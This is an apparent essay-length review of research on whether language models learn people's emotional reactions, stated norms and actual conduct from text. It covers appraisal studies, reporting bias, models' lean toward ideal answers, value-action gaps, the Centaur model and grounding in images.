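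Sun and colleagues then tested whether models can predict where people will disagree. They ran four open models repeatedly on each story and checked whether the models' answers varied most on the appraisals that divided the observers. The rank correlations were between −0.06 and 0.20, close to chance, and giving the models each observer's age, background and personality made little difference. With only five observers per story, the measured disagreement is unreliable, which limits how high the correlation could go. Still, these models seem much worse at predicting how people differ than how they typically react. The test did not include Claude or GPT-5.2.

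How much a model can infer also depends on what people choose to write. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) compares people's social media posts with their descriptions of the events behind the posts. Models trained to identify the author's emotion scored 0.50 out of 1 on the posts and 0.60 on the descriptions. For joy, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74. Human readers were also more accurate when they understood the event better. Someone who posts "finally!!" after an exam expects her friends to know about the exam. A model trained on posts like hers often gets the reaction without the situation that caused it.

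### When unfairness settles the question

A model that has learned typical reactions might rely on one strong cue and give too little weight to the rest of the situation. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) tested this with 432 short scenarios based on the dilemma Nadia faced. Some took place on a game show, others in a business deal or a relationship. The scenarios varied in who had cooperated and who had cheated, whether the main character found the result fair, and whom she held accountable.

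Four fairly small models chose the emotion predicted by appraisal theory 52 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing among the six options. They rated anger higher when the character had cooperated and the other person had cheated. But when a scenario said that the character found the result unfair, some of the models, including Google's Gemma 7B, rated anger high whatever had happened. Accountability made little difference.

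In appraisal theory, a person's emotion depends on how she evaluates an event. To predict whether she will feel angry, a model has to consider both whether she sees the event as unfair and who caused it. If Nadia stole a prize and thought this was unfair to her opponent, she would be more likely to feel guilt or regret than anger.

The study has two weaknesses. Yeo and Jaidka compared the models' answers with the theory's predictions, so we don't know how often people would have given the predicted answer. The models were also small, even for 2025. Still, the results suggest that a model can associate an emotion with its most typical cause and then overuse the association.

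### Too little variety within an emotion

*Too Categorical to be Human* examines this possibility across many emotions. Its 2026 revision compares eight models with people on 270 scenarios that cover 15 emotions, from boredom to pride. The Pennsylvania State University researchers asked people and models to imagine that they had recently been in a situation and felt the emotion it was written for. They then asked 17 questions from a 1985 study of appraisal, such as how pleasant and fair the situation was and how much effort it required.

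The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States, each of whom rated 30 scenarios. After excluding those who skipped too much or failed attention checks, they kept the ratings of 41. Each scenario had 3.7 raters on average, and they used the mean of those ratings.

A scenario's 17 ratings define a point in 17-dimensional space, so the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points. Guilt about snapping at a child and guilt about forgetting a bill are two points in the guilt cloud, and they may lie far apart if one seems much harder to put right than the other.

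To compare two clouds, the researchers used the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two clouds with *n* points each, it pairs every point *x*ᵢ in one with a point in the other, choosing the pairing π that makes the squared distances as small as possible overall:

$$W_2(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-y_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2}$$

The researchers calculated the distance between emotions as the average over all 105 pairs. To measure the spread within an emotion, they split its scenarios into two random halves, measured the distance between the halves, and averaged over 30 splits. A high ratio of the distance between emotions to the spread within them means that the emotions are clearly separated and that the scenarios for each emotion are much alike.

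| Source of ratings | Between emotions | Within an emotion | Ratio | Ratio with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | – |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 |
| GPT o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| Phi-4 | 5.32 | 2.50 | 2.13 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.39 | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.42 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.73 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.43 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 1.72 |
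| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 |

For both models and people, pleasantness separates emotions most, and pleasant emotions lie far from unpleasant ones. But every model has a higher ratio than people do, and the three newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B, have the highest. Greater general ability has therefore not brought models closer to people in this respect.

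A simple program that predicts the emotion from the 17 ratings scored 0.63 to 0.80 with the models' ratings but only 0.26 with people's (chance is 0.07). With people's ratings, it labeled 47 percent of shame scenarios as guilt and half of disgust scenarios as contempt, compared with 23 and 17 percent with the models' ratings.

### How much of the difference is noise

People's ratings contain errors that a model's single rating doesn't, such as those from moving a slider carelessly. With three or four raters per scenario, these errors don't fully cancel, so scenarios for the same emotion look more different than they are.

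The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They estimated what the human ratio would be with an unlimited number of raters and got 1.39, well below the lowest model's ratio. They also added random noise to the models' ratings, in proportion to how much people had disagreed about each scenario. The resulting ratios, shown in the last column of the table, are all still higher than people's, although QwQ 32B's smaller spread within emotions was no longer reliably different from people's.

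But the noise removed 55 to 79 percent of the gap in that spread across the eight models, so disagreement among raters could account for that much of it. The spread for Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, rose from 2.15 to 2.96, against 3.60 for people. The models therefore still seem more uniform than people, but the difference is considerably smaller than in the raw numbers.

Some of this disagreement reflects consistent differences in how people see situations, rather than error. The researchers found that how a person departed from the other raters on half of her scenarios correlated at 0.66 with how she departed from them on the other half. The study's main results average over raters, so they leave out these differences and concern only how an emotion varies from one situation to another.

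The models also resembled one another. For the same emotion, two models were 2.37 apart on average, while two randomly chosen groups of about five people were 4.14 apart. Models from the same company weren't noticeably more alike than models from different companies, so the researchers suspect that similar training text is the cause. Here too, adding noise made a large difference, raising the distance between models to 3.76. Separately, the researchers corrected for each model having rated more scenarios than each group of people, which raised the distance from 2.38 to 2.77. Both corrections together might close much of the remaining gap.

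A different measure uses only the order of the appraisals for each emotion, with 0 meaning no agreement and 1 meaning identical order. Agreement was 0.90 among the models and 0.62 among the groups of people. The groups of people agreed with each other nearly as much as the models did about happiness, but far less about disgust.

### Imagined situations and scenarios from a model

The researchers started with about five scenarios per emotion, based on what participants in the 1985 study had reported, and had GPT-4o expand the set. Two human annotators checked each of 308 candidates and both accepted 272 of them. Annotators who rejected a scenario could write a replacement. Two members of the research team then reviewed the remaining 294 scenarios, edited them where necessary and kept 270 that they considered unambiguous.

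A model asked for examples of guilt probably writes typical ones, and other models may also treat them as typical. This could make the models' ratings more uniform than they would be for events from people's lives. But people rated the same scenarios, and their ratings still varied more than the models' did. Comparing ratings of the scenarios that came from people with ratings of those that came from GPT-4o would help show whether the source matters.

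The participants were also imagining their reactions. People sometimes predict reactions wrongly, as when the public expected people to be more likely to keep lost wallets that held more money. Someone who imagines feeling guilty may rely partly on general ideas about guilt, which a model also learns from text. This would probably make people's answers more like the models', so the difference between the models' answers and people's actual reactions may be larger than measured. The studies of events people had lived through avoid this problem, but each writer rated a different event, so researchers can't separate differences between people from differences between situations.

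Naming the emotion in the question could also have pushed the models toward a stereotype. When the researchers removed the name, the models' emotions became somewhat less distinct, but all eight models still had higher ratios than people, who had seen the name. Without the name, the models described a different emotion from the intended one 47 percent of the time, as judged by another model. They often described frustration and never described contempt.

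Asking a model to answer as a person from Japan or Nigeria barely changed its answers. Giving it a personality, such as a disagreeable one, made them more varied but usually moved them further from people's ratings.

### When the pattern appears in training

This uniformity could come from the text or from post-training. The researchers tested six stages of Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish versions from throughout its training. At the pretraining stage, the spread within emotions and the distance between emotions were both already lower than people's. The distance between emotions rose sharply after *mid-training*, a stage between ordinary pretraining and post-training in which the developers used text with a lot of reasoning. Instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning changed neither measure much.

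So post-training doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least in this family of models. The researchers suggest that learning to predict internet text makes a model's idea of each emotion too uniform, because many writers describe the same typical causes. But the pretraining result might also occur if the model barely understood the questions and gave similar ratings to most scenarios, which would leave little variety within emotions and little distance between them. Larger models with published training stages would make a better test.

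### Knowing the typical reaction

Knowing how people typically react is very useful for copying human values. An AI that knows most people would be angry at Nadia's opponent can avoid treating its users as he treated her. The lack of variety in models' predictions matters when someone's reaction is unusual. If Nadia doesn't mind losing the money but can't forgive herself for trusting a stranger, an AI that assumes the typical reaction will sympathize with her about the wrong thing.

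These tests provide less evidence about the reward function. The annotators for *Too Categorical to be Human* checked that its scenarios were common in daily life, and people have written about such situations many times. A model can predict reactions to them without knowing how innate drives would produce a reaction to something new.

Some results suggest what the models are missing. After pleasantness, the most important difference among scenarios in people's ratings was mainly how much effort they required, which psychologists associate with arousal. In the models' ratings, it was mainly who was responsible. Models also put emotions further apart when they differed in who was to blame, which made almost no difference for people. Writers write a lot about blame and less about how tiring a situation is. Ogg and colleagues also found the weakest agreement on arousal. But the models that Sun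 and colleagues tested judged the strength of other people's emotions better than human observers did, so models may have more trouble judging how much a situation demands of the body than how strongly people say they felt.

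## Whether text records stated ideals or actual conduct

Models are fairly good at predicting what people say they would feel. People's actual behavior is harder to learn from text, because it often differs from what they say about it. If text mostly records *stated norms* (what people say one should do or value), a model trained on it may learn much less about *enacted behavior* (what people in fact do). The gap would be largest for trade-offs, which people reveal mainly through their actions.

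### What people say and what they do

In the early 1930s, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, and he expected many hotels and restaurants to turn his companions away. Only one of the 251 places they visited did. Six months later, he wrote to all 251 and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no. He published the results in *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934).

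Anyone who had read only the letters would have expected hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away. The comparison is rough, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk, and the couple had a white professor with them. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) describes the study as relatively robust but says that nobody could repeat it today.

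*Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that people commonly misread LaPiere's (1934) study as showing a conflict between attitudes and behavior. On this reading, a true attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, so the owners showed theirs when they admitted guests at the front desk, and the questionnaire failed to measure it. An AI that copied the values in the questionnaire replies would turn away guests whom the owners themselves let in.

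Later research has often compared what people intend to do with what they then do. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, conclude from a large literature that people don't always carry out their intentions. In an earlier analysis of 47 experiments, they had found that programs that strengthened people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behavior by only 0.36. Jekauc et al. (2025) describe the gap as a persistent problem in health psychology. Strong intentions predict behavior better than weak ones and change less over time, according to Conner and Norman (2022) in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*.

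Text gives only weak clues about how strong an intention is. A man who posts on January 1 that he is taking up running may be serious or may be joining in with his friends. If he gives up in February, he probably won't post about it, so the text contains his resolution but not the fact that he quit.

A learner can't correct for this by assuming that people always behave a little worse than they say, because the direction of the error depends on the topic. The runner behaves worse, but LaPiere's hotel owners behaved better than their letters suggested, and people who received a wallet full of money behaved better than the public expected. Often only a record of conduct can show the direction of the error.

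### How writing filters conduct

Gordon and Van Durme (2013) pointed out in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens, a mismatch they called *reporting bias*. In counts from about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "blinked" about 390,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 73 times as often as "was punctual".

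Reporting bias distorts what a model learns about conduct more than what it learns about norms. A model can easily learn the norm of punctuality from a story in which a man is late and his friend is annoyed. But if it took the frequency of lateness in text at face value, it would conclude that almost nobody is ever on time. For murder, a model can correct for this bias using the rates that governments publish and journalists write about, but nobody publishes how often people who are running late still stop to help a stranger with a stroller.

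Writers also adjust the truth to make a good impression, and how much they adjust it depends on who will read it. In *Everybody Lies* (2017), Seth Stephens-Davidowitz compares how people complete the phrase "my husband is". Common endings include "the best" and "my best friend" on social media, and "a jerk" and "annoying" in Google searches. The searches aren't a fair sample of marriages either, because people with a problem are more likely to search for help. But public posts are much more likely than private searches to end up in training data, so a model is trained on more of the flattering descriptions.

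The people who write the most aren't typical either. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that a quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of the tweets by American adults. People who write little often appear in the text only through someone else's description, if they appear at all.

Where the writers of the training text come from can affect how a model retells other people's values. Johnson et al. (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, had a 2021 version of the base model GPT-3 summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The summaries described Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, as a call for immigration control. Summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because many countries had already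 agreed on the wording.

This version of GPT-3 predated extensive post-training, so the changes probably came from the pretraining text. The evidence is a set of interpreted examples from one old model, so we can't use it to estimate how often such changes happen.

### Confessions, gossip, court records and novels

Some writing records conduct, including conduct the writer would rather hide. On April 3, 1663, Samuel Pepys, an English navy official, received a captain's letter with money folded inside. He wrote in his diary that he shook out the coins before he looked at the paper, so that he could later say he had seen no money in it. From this entry, a model could learn that officials weren't supposed to take such gifts, that at least one did, and that he cared about being able to deny it without quite lying.

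Few people confess in detail, and those who do it in public choose what to confess. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. *Scruples*, a research dataset from 2021, contains 32,000 of these stories with 625,000 judgments. The stories are about real conduct, but each comes from one side of a quarrel, and people who are certain they behaved well or badly have little reason to ask. People who gossip are describing someone else's conduct, so they aren't giving their own side of a quarrel. However, they prefer to talk about scandals rather than ordinary decency, and most gossip is never written down.

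Court records also mostly describe unusual events, but they mention ordinary conduct in passing. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, describe almost 200,000 trials between 1674 and 1913. Witnesses had to explain what they were doing when they saw the theft or the fight. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth used their answers to estimate how long Londoners worked, and found that many still took Mondays off around 1750 but no longer did by 1800. The witnesses had little reason to misstate their working hours, since the court wasn't judging how much they worked.

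Fiction can show what a character does when she is alone, which no witness could report. But the writer invents that behavior, and readers accept it if it seems believable. Fiction is therefore better evidence of how people think others behave than of how people actually behave.

Text contains a great deal of conduct, both good and bad, but not in proportion to how often it occurs. A model trained on it should be able to describe many of the things people do in a given situation, but will be less reliable about how many people do each of them.

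### Answers between the average and the ideal

In *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues tested whether a model's answers lean toward what it treats as ideal. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of how many hours a hundred people spent on it, with a grade from A+ to D− next to each number. They drew the hours from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Depending on the version, the best grades went to long hours, short hours, or hours near the mean. The researchers asked the model to pick a sample number of hours and, separately, to state the average. They ran each version a hundred times.

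| Hours with the best grades | Average the model stated | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Short | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 stated the average almost perfectly in every version. But the numbers it picked shifted toward the better grades, even though the prompt didn't ask for a good number. The downward shifts were much larger than the upward ones, which we wouldn't expect from a simple pull toward the ideal. When the researchers assigned the grades at random or left them out, the numbers didn't shift significantly.

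They also tested 15 models on 500 familiar topics, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. For each topic they asked for the average *A*, the ideal *I* and a sample *S*, and calculated how far the sample had moved from the average toward the ideal:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{A-S}{A-I}$$

A value of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a value of 1 means it equals the ideal. Across topics, the samples fell on the ideal side of the average significantly more often than expected by chance.

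People's sample answers also lean from what they consider average toward what they consider ideal. In an earlier study by Bear and colleagues, people put the average at 3.38 hours of television and the ideal at 1.63, and their sample answers averaged 2.87, which is 29 percent of the way to the ideal. If people's casual statements about how others live lean this way, then so does the text that models learn from, and a model could learn to do the same just by imitating it.

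But GPT-4 and people differed in the details. In the 2024 version of the research, how far GPT-4 leaned on a topic was unrelated to how far people leaned on it (correlation −0.02). GPT-4's ideals were also stricter. It gave zero as the ideal for 19 topics, nearly half of those in the comparison, while people did so for one. People put the ideal share of high school students who drink underage at about 14 percent, while GPT-4 put it at zero, as a school's rules would. The human answer may include some tolerance for teenagers, which is part of what people value and is less likely to appear in an official document.

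These measurements may be unreliable. An appendix to the 2024 version lists the model's answers with randomness turned off. The model's sample was 3 for most topics, including the number of dollars a person cheats on taxes, and 4 for the number of calories a person eats in a day. These answers reflect neither an average nor an ideal, and probably result from a misreading of the request. The glubbing experiment is more convincing because the researchers controlled both the numbers and the grades.

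Favoring the ideal could do harm in practice. According to a later summary of the research, also called *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), GPT-4 acting as a doctor tended to choose recovery times shorter than its own stated average. Patients would like to recover quickly, but a hospital that used these times to plan its capacity would run out of beds.

These models could describe the average but didn't reproduce it in their behavior. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the correct behavior was to choose among several options with equal probability. More than 94 percent of the calls to a model produced the same option. For some tasks, the options' scores differed by over 14 nats (a logarithmic unit), or odds of more than a million to one. The paper also cites earlier work on opinion surveys, in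 which asking a model to describe the distribution of answers gave better results than collecting its answers one by one.

Someone who wants to know how many receptionists would return a wallet should therefore ask a model to estimate the percentage. If the model is instead asked to play a receptionist a thousand times, it could return the wallet every time, even if its direct estimate would be well below 100%.

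### Expecting people to be rational

Suppose you can have $45 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but many people take the $45. They give up $5 on average in exchange for certainty, and psychologists have collected a lot of data on such trade-offs.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 such problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the option worth more on average. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61.

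Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people did.

The models were much better at inferring preferences from choices. In a 2017 study, people ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. For example, someone who takes one red candy when she could have had two others probably likes red candy a lot. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. People interpret each other's choices as if the choosers were almost perfectly rational, and GPT-4o did the same.

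Human explanations of behavior help a model rule out absurd motives, but if they also make people seem more consistent than they are, the model will misjudge what people do when money, risk or effort is involved. Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that editing also contributes by removing mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles before anyone trains on them. They also didn't ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so we don't know whether GPT-4o did worse than a person would have.

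The models in that study date from early 2024, and later ones may differ. Bini et al. (2026) tested several families of models with experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. On tasks about preferences, the answers became more like people's as the models became larger or more advanced. On tasks about beliefs, advanced models often gave the rational answer. The models were giving their own answers rather than predicting people's, but the results are evidence against the idea that better models always look more rational. Models may still behave too well in groups. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more inclined to cooperate than people, and that a society of models was more uniform than a human one.

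### Stated values and chosen actions

People give more flattering answers to a questionnaire when they think someone is judging them. Salecha and colleagues found the same pattern in models in *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (2024). When a prompt included more questions from a personality test, a model could more easily recognize the test, and its answers moved toward traits people admire, such as agreeableness and low anxiety. GPT-4's scores shifted by up to 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, and Llama 3's by 0.98. Current models may behave differently, but the result shows why a model's description of itself is weak evidence of how it will act.

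In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared the values models state with the actions they choose. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values, a model described one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The researchers then asked the models being tested how far they agreed with the value and, separately, which of the two actions they would choose.

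In one case, GPT-4o-mini's answer stated disagreement with the value "social power" in matters of health in Nigeria, but the model then chose the action that expressed this value. One action in the dataset that expresses social power is deciding which doctor one's whole family will see and making sure they all comply.

Shen and colleagues measured consistency with an F1 score, for which 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini had the best average, 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the worst, 0.18. Several models were less consistent in African and Asian scenarios. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.51 for the United States but 0.30 for Uganda. This gap might exist because models' training text contains less about life in Uganda, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

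The F1 scores make the problem look larger than it is. GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 cases (15 percent). An F1 score normally leaves out matching answers in one of the two categories, which here would be the cases in which the model agreed with the value and also acted on it. Some of the conflicts may come from the test itself, because annotators who checked a sample of the actions judged only 88 percent of them correct.

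Choosing between two written descriptions is also not much like acting. LaPiere's owners were deciding whether to rent a room to a couple in front of them, whereas the models only answered two kinds of question. The study had no human participants for comparison, so the models could have learned the inconsistency from people. The study still shows that developers can't infer a model's values from its statements alone, even when the action is only more text.

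### What post-training adds to the text

Assistants go through both pretraining and post-training, and either could cause their idealized answers. Raters probably prefer polite and responsible responses, and training on their preferences could make a model describe the world as more polite and responsible than it is. Researchers have to compare assistants with base models to separate the two causes.

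Sivaprasad and colleagues tested both kinds of Llama model. In their 2025 summary, they report that the pull toward the ideal grows with model size and with post-training. The effect of size suggests that some of the pull comes from the text, since larger models generally predict text better. But they write that the research separates the possible causes "only coarsely".

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. OpenAI's base models answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Its models trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes. One of these models often put almost all its probability on a single answer, even where the public was divided.

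The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports a similar result. It treats many runs of a model as a population of individuals and measures how much they differ, for instance in the colors they associate with words. Models trained on human or synthetic preferences varied less than base models or models with instruction tuning alone. But no model varied as much as people do, so post-training can't be the only cause. This fits the finding about Olmo 3, where emotions already lacked variety at the pretraining stage.

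Post-training may remove less knowledge than these results suggest. Lake et al. (2025) gave base models a few examples and some hints about what a response should contain. The models' responses then resembled assistants' responses as closely as those of different assistants resembled one another. They conclude that post-training selects useful behavior the base model already had and doesn't extend it. If so, the base model learned both the assistant's good manners and the bad manners it no longer shows from text.

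This makes the base model the better source for some kinds of information about values. An assistant model's answers reflect the norms it has learned and conform to them, but forecasting how many people will keep a wallet they find requires information about the full range of conduct, including that of people who keep it. A base model is still limited by what people chose to write down, and later selection cannot recover what they left out.

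### Training on records of choices

Training a model on what people did in experiments is one way around the limits of writing. Liu and colleagues note that the psychologists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tried this in 2023 with a collection of gambles. The model predicted people's choices about as well as programs built to do so.

Binz, Schulz and many co-authors presented Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They wrote out the data from 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, and what he or she chose. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. They then continued training Llama 3.1 70B on this text. They used the same loss as in pretraining but calculated it only for the words that stood for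 people's choices, so the model was trained only to predict what people did.

On participants it had not been trained on, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialized models that psychologists had developed for the experiments. Centaur thus typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, and Llama gave about 56 percent. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, for example from spaceships to flying carpets, and on some kinds of tasks that weren't in Psych-101.

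Llama was pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, including many psychology papers, but further training on a much smaller set of recorded choices still improved its predictions considerably. So pretraining hadn't taught the model something about how people choose, or at least had taught it in a form that the model didn't use.

Critics doubt that Centaur learned how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), tested it on a memory task in which people can repeat about seven digits, and Centaur repeated 256. When asked for reaction times, it gave some of 1 millisecond, which is impossible for a person. That test is somewhat unfair because Centaur's training data did not include reaction times, but a model of human cognition should still reflect the limits of human speed and memory.

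Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to always answer "J". A person who read this would answer "J". The language model Centaur still predicted, with some success, what people had chosen under the original instructions. Its predictions were best with the original instructions, so it makes some use of them. But it must also rely on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as that people tend to repeat a choice that has just won. These patterns are facts about conduct, and a model can use them without having learned what the person was trying to achieve.

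Sarah Schröder and colleagues make a criticism that bears more directly on values in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They asked people and models to rate the morality of short descriptions, then changed a few words so that the meaning changed a lot. For instance, cutting off a village elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". People's ratings changed much more than those of the models, including Centaur. A model that rates both acts alike has learned which words tend to go with wrongdoing, and would mispredict how people treat someone who shaves the elder.

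Psych-101 also covers a narrow range of choices and people. Most of its experiments ask people to learn which button pays more, remember items or choose between gambles, usually for small amounts of money. The participants knew they were in a study and came mostly from rich Western countries, as the researchers acknowledge. Hardly any of the choices resemble that of the receptionist, who was holding a stranger's money and didn't know that anyone was recording what she did. Training on records of choices can improve a model's knowledge of trade-offs, but only for the kinds of choice that someone has recorded, and even a perfect record wouldn't show which drives led people to choose as they did.

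Field experiments such as the wallet study come closer to providing the missing evidence. But each measures only one or two trade-offs, so it would take a great many to cover what people give up for their friends, their pride or an afternoon off. Shops, banks and phone companies already hold much larger records of what people do. But a bank statement might show that a woman sent her brother $500, and not whether he had asked for it, what she would otherwise have bought, or whether she was glad to help.

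## Whether images, video or a body would supply what text lacks

A video of a woman reading her brother's thank-you card might show whether she was glad to help him, which a bank statement doesn't show. Many recent models learn from images and video as well as text, and some researchers want to build machines with bodies that can be harmed. Images and video could supply one kind of data, and bodies a very different kind.

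Suppose a camera films a runner who comes home on a hot day and drinks a glass of water. The video contains *sensory data*, which show what the world is like, such as how big the glass is and how fast she drinks. As she drinks, her brain produces an *evaluative signal*, which shows how good or bad her state is for her. This signal makes the first glass a relief and would make a fifth one unpleasant. The camera records some of the signal's effects, such as her sigh when she puts the glass down, but not the signal itself.

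### What images add to words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of thousands of English words with ratings people had given in two earlier projects. Seven of the rated features were fairly abstract, such as valence, arousal and concreteness. Others were how much people experience a thing through six senses, including the sense of the body's interior, or through movements of five parts of the body. For example, one question was how much people experience "flower" through actions of the torso.

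GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM learned from text only, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini also learned from images. The models would answer the instructions written for people by saying they had no body, so the researchers instead asked them how humans experience each thing.

Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the abstract features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of the sensory and movement results came from GPT-4. They suggest that writers may rarely describe movements, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

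Text alone was nearly enough for models to learn valence, the feature closest to what people care about. GPT-3.5's average valence ratings correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4's at 0.93. For arousal, the correlation was 0.64 for both models. The correlation for concreteness rose much more, from 0.71 to 0.93. If images caused these improvements, GPT-4 learned a lot from them about what things are like and very little about how good or exciting people find them.

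We can't be sure that images caused these improvements. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the features most closely tied to sight improved most, and the strength of that tie accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement between features. From PaLM to Gemini, it accounted for only 26 percent. The researchers call this a pilot analysis because companies disclose little about how they train their models, and the models in each pair may differ in many other ways. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text model, did about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may achieve much of what images seemed to add.

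The results for sensations inside the body, such as hunger and thirst, give another reason for doubt. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people was 1.84 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's was only 0.11 below. Images are unlikely to explain this improvement, because photographs show hunger only on people's faces. If images did explain it, Gemini should also have done better than PaLM, but it did worse (4.06 below, compared with 3.46).

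Xu and colleagues collected the GPT ratings in 2023. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 newer models by having them list properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier experiments. It found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. But it also found some internal features in Google's Gemma models related to the senses, inner states and social life. Models may therefore represent bodily and emotional associations that they don't bring up on their own.

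Some of the missing information can also come from human ratings. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings of senses and movement substantially improved a model's other ratings. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory information language already contains, and whether hearing, taste or smell would add anything to text and images. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they learned from images would settle this for values, but nobody has done it yet.

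### Predicting feelings from pictures

Images might matter more for predicting how people react to what they see. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 computer vision models on pictures that people had rated for pleasantness, arousal or beauty. The main group was 72 networks trained only to name the objects in photographs.

Such a network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers. The researchers took 899 of 900 photographs and calculated which weighted sum of these numbers best matched people's average ratings. They used the weights to predict the rating of the one photograph they had left out, then repeated the procedure for each of the others. Because raters disagree, even a perfect model couldn't match the averages exactly, so the researchers adjusted the score:

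$$\text{share explained}=\frac{r^2}{r_{\text{split}}^2}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and *r*₍split₎ is the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the raters, corrected for the smaller groups. For arousal, these were 0.688 and 0.963, which gives a share of 0.51. Across all the ratings and a second set of pictures, the networks explained 53.5 percent on average. The best model trained only on images explained 72.9 percent.

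Untrained networks did far worse. Networks trained on photographs without object names did as well as those trained with the names. So when a network learns what the world looks like, it seems to sort pictures in a way that also separates pleasant ones from unpleasant ones. Conwell and colleagues conclude that perception may contribute more to feelings than many theories suggest. But the feeling could still depend mainly on the body. People may find a picture of a wound unpleasant because injuries hurt, and a network that recognizes wounds could predict that reaction without any knowledge of pain.

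The networks learned to tell wounds from sunsets from the photographs, but the information about which of them people prefer came from the ratings. If a species enjoyed wounds and disliked sunsets, and its ratings were the exact reverse of ours, the weights fitted to those ratings would all change sign and the predictions would be just as accurate.

Encouragingly, 900 rated photographs were enough, which suggests that a model that already represents the world well may need relatively little evaluative data. But the weights didn't always work for new kinds of pictures. Weights fitted to the beauty of landscapes in one collection predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other with a correlation of about 0.46, while those fitted to faces reached only 0.055 on average for the other collection. The networks were also much worse at predicting one person's ratings than the group's average, with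 correlations of about 0.4 for individuals, and they did worst for people with unusual tastes.

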